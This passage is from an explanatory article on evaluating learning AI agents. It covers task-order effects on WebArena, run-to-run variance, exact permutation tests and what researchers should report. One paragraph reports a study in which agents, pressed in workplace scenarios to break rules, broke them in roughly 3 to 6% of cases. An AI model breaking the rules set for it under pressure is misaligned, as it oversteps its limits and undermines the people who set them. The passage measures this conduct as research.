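| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points in the default task order became an average loss of 4.5 points in the shuffled orders. Most of the change came from GitLab tasks, where its success rate fell from 59% to 46% in both shuffled orders, and shopping tasks, where it fell from 53% to between 42% and 44%. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders, so shuffling does not always hurt the method.

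The effect also appeared with other models on WebArena. With GPT-OSS-120B, ReasoningBank scored 40.5% in the default order and 37.0% in a shuffled order, compared with 40.6% without memory. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 51.0% and 48.0%, compared with 49.0% without memory.

Starting with easy tasks could plausibly explain the difference, because an agent that succeeds at first fills its memory with methods that work. But shuffling can also separate related tasks that were next to each other, which would make recent lessons less useful. Running the tasks from hard to easy, with related tasks kept together, would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the shuffled result is the better guide for the phone company, because its customers' requests don't arrive in order of difficulty.

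Ye and colleagues recovered some of the loss by giving the memory writer better information. They specified that the agent had only a browser, because the memory writer kept recommending programming interfaces that the agent couldn't use. They also added error messages from failed clicks and the criteria by which the benchmark graded each task. With all three additions, ReasoningBank regained 2.9 of the 5.0 points it had lost in the first shuffled order and 1.1 of the 4.1 points in the second, but it still did worse than the agent without memory. A deployed agent wouldn't normally have the grading criteria, so a company might recover less.

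### Five runs of the telecom experiment

Hsu and Lu published every run's score, so their study is a good example for working through the statistics. The table gives each run's final pass^3 on the 66 held-out tasks.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.773 | 0.424 | 0.652 | 0.621 | 0.833 |
| GRACE without structural analysis | 0.273 | 0.303 | 0.030 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
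| Flat text | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.182 | 0.152 | 0.136 |

The best GRACE run solved almost twice as many tasks reliably as the worst. Part of this spread could come from noise in the tests. Hsu and Lu tested the final checkpoint of run 2 three times and got pass^3 scores of 0.409, 0.485 and 0.379, a standard deviation of 0.055. Three tests give only a rough estimate, but if the attempts are independent, test noise in pass^3 on 66 tasks can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{0.25/66}\approx 0.062$.

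The five final GRACE scores have a standard deviation of 0.158, so test noise accounts for at most about 15% of their variance. The rest comes from differences in what the agents learned, so retesting the same agents adds little precision. The standard error of GRACE's average is 0.071. Testing every final checkpoint three times would lower it to about 0.068, and adding a sixth learning run would lower it to about 0.065.

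A single run could have misled the researchers. In run 2, GRACE's score fell from 0.621 to 0.424 during the last phase, while it rose in the other four runs. Anyone who saw only run 2 would have reported that GRACE fails when picture messages become common again. At checkpoint 6, if each of the five GRACE runs is paired with each of the five runs without structural analysis, the version without structural analysis scores higher in nine of the 25 pairs.

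### An exact test for a handful of runs

With so few runs, it is hard to check whether scores follow the bell-shaped distribution that many statistical tests assume. An exact permutation test doesn't need that assumption. To compare GRACE with the flat-text method, we start by supposing that the choice of method makes no difference. The ten final scores could then have been divided between the methods in any way, and each division into two groups of five would be equally likely. There are

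$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

such divisions. For each one, we calculate the difference between the two group averages and count how often it is at least as large as the real difference, in either direction.

Every GRACE score is higher than every flat-text score. Of the 252 ways to label five of the ten scores as GRACE and the other five as flat-text, only the actual labelling and its reverse give a difference this large. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252 ≈ 0.008, the lowest possible with five runs per method.

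The p-value for the comparison with the version that lacks structural analysis is 0.016 because of a tie. That version's best run and GRACE's worst run both scored 0.424, or 28 of the 66 tasks. Swapping the two scores leaves the difference unchanged, so four of the 252 possible divisions are as extreme as the real one. If the researchers had tested GRACE's run 2 only once and got 0.485, the p-value would have been 0.008.

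The number of runs sets a limit on what this test can show, however large the difference is.

| Runs per method | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs per method, a test can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 unless it assumes something about how the results are distributed. Welch's test, which Ye and colleagues used, can go below 0.05 because it assumes a normal distribution, but three runs are too few to check that.

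Comparing two checkpoints from the same runs requires counting the possibilities differently. If nothing had changed between checkpoints 6 and 10, each run's score would be equally likely to have risen or fallen by the same amount. Five runs give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of rises and falls, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 ≈ 0.063. GRACE's average score rose by 0.130 between these checkpoints, but run 2's score fell slightly, so the exact p-value is 0.125. The evidence that GRACE beats the flat-text method is much stronger than the evidence that GRACE was still improving.

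Researchers who run many tests also need to allow for chance results. Hsu and Lu compared GRACE with two other methods at three checkpoints, which makes six tests on pass^3 alone. A simple and rather strict correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by six, to about 0.0083. At that threshold, GRACE's lead over the flat-text method is still significant at checkpoints 6 and 10, but its lead over the version without structural analysis isn't significant at any checkpoint.

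A low p-value is also little guide to the size of the effect. The final lead over the flat-text method averages 0.470, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.336 to 0.594. That interval corresponds to reliably solving between 22 and 39 more tasks.

### What the repeats held fixed

The five runs of each method used the same task split, batches, batch order, starting instruction, agent model and simulated customer. The spread in their results therefore measures only the effect of chance in the models and the software. It doesn't show how GRACE would perform if mobile-data complaints came first or if different tasks were drawn from the telecom pool.

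The WebArena results show why this limit matters. Shuffling the order changed ReasoningBank's average by about six points, which repeated runs in the default order could not have revealed. The telecom stream opens with picture-message tasks, which contain more faults, so a method that copes well with a hard start might lose some of its lead if the stream began with easier tasks.

Researchers can include the effect of order without adding runs. They could run each method once on each of five streams rather than five times on one stream, using the same five streams for every method. The spread would then reflect order as well as chance. Comparing the methods stream by stream would remove much of the effect that a difficult order has on all of them. Six streams would be better than five, because the smallest p-value an exact test can give is 0.063 with five matched pairs and 0.031 with six.

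Researchers studying a shift in user tasks have to control the order of the phases. They can still shuffle the tasks within each phase, draw new tasks for each stream, and start half the streams with phase B.

### Repeating a training run

Training a model's weights is also a learning run, and it usually takes far more computing than building up a text memory. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, trained a small agent model by reinforcement learning on eight different collections of tasks. The main run took about 46 hours on 24 graphics processors. The researchers then compared three models trained on the best of the eight collections. They saved these models after different numbers of training steps and used a different learning rate for one, so the three were not exact repeats.

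The three models' average scores differed by at most 1.6 points on the benchmarks the researchers had used during development, and by at most 2.0 points on those they had held back. Scores varied more on individual benchmarks. For example, the models solved 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Here, much of the variation came from testing. When Raoof and colleagues tested one model twice, most benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and one benchmark with only 50 tasks changed by about 11. In the telecom study, most of the variation came from learning. A likely reason for the difference is that each step of the reinforcement learning averaged over 512 attempts, so one lucky attempt had little influence, whereas a memory system can write a rule after a single conversation. Three near-repeats of one training recipe aren't enough to show that the difference is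 general.

The best of the eight task collections led the next by 4.3 points on average over three benchmarks, more than the spread of about two points between the near-repeats. The six weakest lay within 2.1 points of each other, so another round of training could easily reorder them. Raoof and colleagues repeated only the winner, which they had picked for its high score, so we don't know how much the other scores would vary.

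### When the original model is no longer available

An experiment repeated a year later may not test the same agent, because the original model may no longer be available. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent model in the telecom study, was due to be retired on 16 October 2026. The same model also converted the original instruction into GRACE's starting graph. Hsu and Lu warn that another model may divide the text into larger or smaller pieces, so replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash could change the graph as well as the agent.

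If a later study with a new model finds the same ranking of methods, the result becomes more general. If the ranking changes, nobody can tell whether the first result was luck or depended on the old model. Differences can be hard to interpret even when the model stays the same. ReasoningBank reported a gain of 7.2 points on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Ye and colleagues found a gain of only 2.0 points with the same model on all 812 tasks. They had also changed the harness, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the original result was wrong.

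Moving a saved memory to a new model doesn't preserve the agent's behavior either. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same written persona and the same record of past decisions. The agents then faced workplace scenarios in which someone pressed them to break a rule. They followed the rule in 97.1% of cases with Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. Gemma's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant, though only narrowly for DeepSeek. When the researchers reloaded the same text into the same model, the rates changed by at most 0.8 points, which chance could explain.

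The text also raised Gemma's rate by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models. Without the text, Gemma would have followed the rules less often than GLM did with it. Kang and colleagues wrote the persona and the memories themselves, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to a memory that a model has built from its own experience. Such a memory might suit that model especially well and lose more of its effect when moved to another.

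An agent's environment also changes over time. Ye and colleagues had to remove some SCUBA tasks because website updates had made them invalid.

What researchers publish determines which parts of an experiment others can still repeat:

| What the researchers keep | What others can do later | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The division and order of the tasks, and the benchmark's exact revision | Give another agent the same test | Recreate the original agent |
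| The memory or instruction at every checkpoint | Look for bad rules, or test the text with another model | Separate the text's effect from that of a new model |
| Complete transcripts | Grade the attempts again and trace how a lesson arose | Find out how another run would have gone |
| Open weights, with the harness and serving software | Run new learning runs with the same model | Reproduce a run word for word, unless they also control the sources of randomness in serving |

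The replication program that Hsu and Lu released checks the benchmark's revision before it starts, but anyone who uses it has to generate new conversations through the companies' services. A team that knows its model will soon become unavailable can run the old and new models on the same tasks in the same week to measure directly how much the change of model matters.

### What to report

Readers need at least the following information to judge an experiment on a learning agent:

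- The number of complete learning runs for each method, and the score of every run. An average of 0.661 doesn't reveal that one run finished at 0.424.
- Any runs that crashed or that the researchers left out, with the reason.
- The number of tests of each checkpoint and the number of attempts per task, reported separately from the number of runs.
- The order of the tasks, how many orders the researchers tried, and whether all methods received the same ones.
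- Everything that stayed the same between runs, so that readers know which kinds of variation the error bars leave out.
- The results of an agent without memory and of a run without a shift, repeated as often as the main condition.
- Scores for each type of request at every checkpoint tested, in every run.
- The statistical test, with learning runs as the unit, and the total number of comparisons.
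- The exact versions of the agent model, the simulated user, any judge, the harness and the benchmark, with the dates of the runs.
- Where to find the task division, the prompts, the saved memories and the transcripts.
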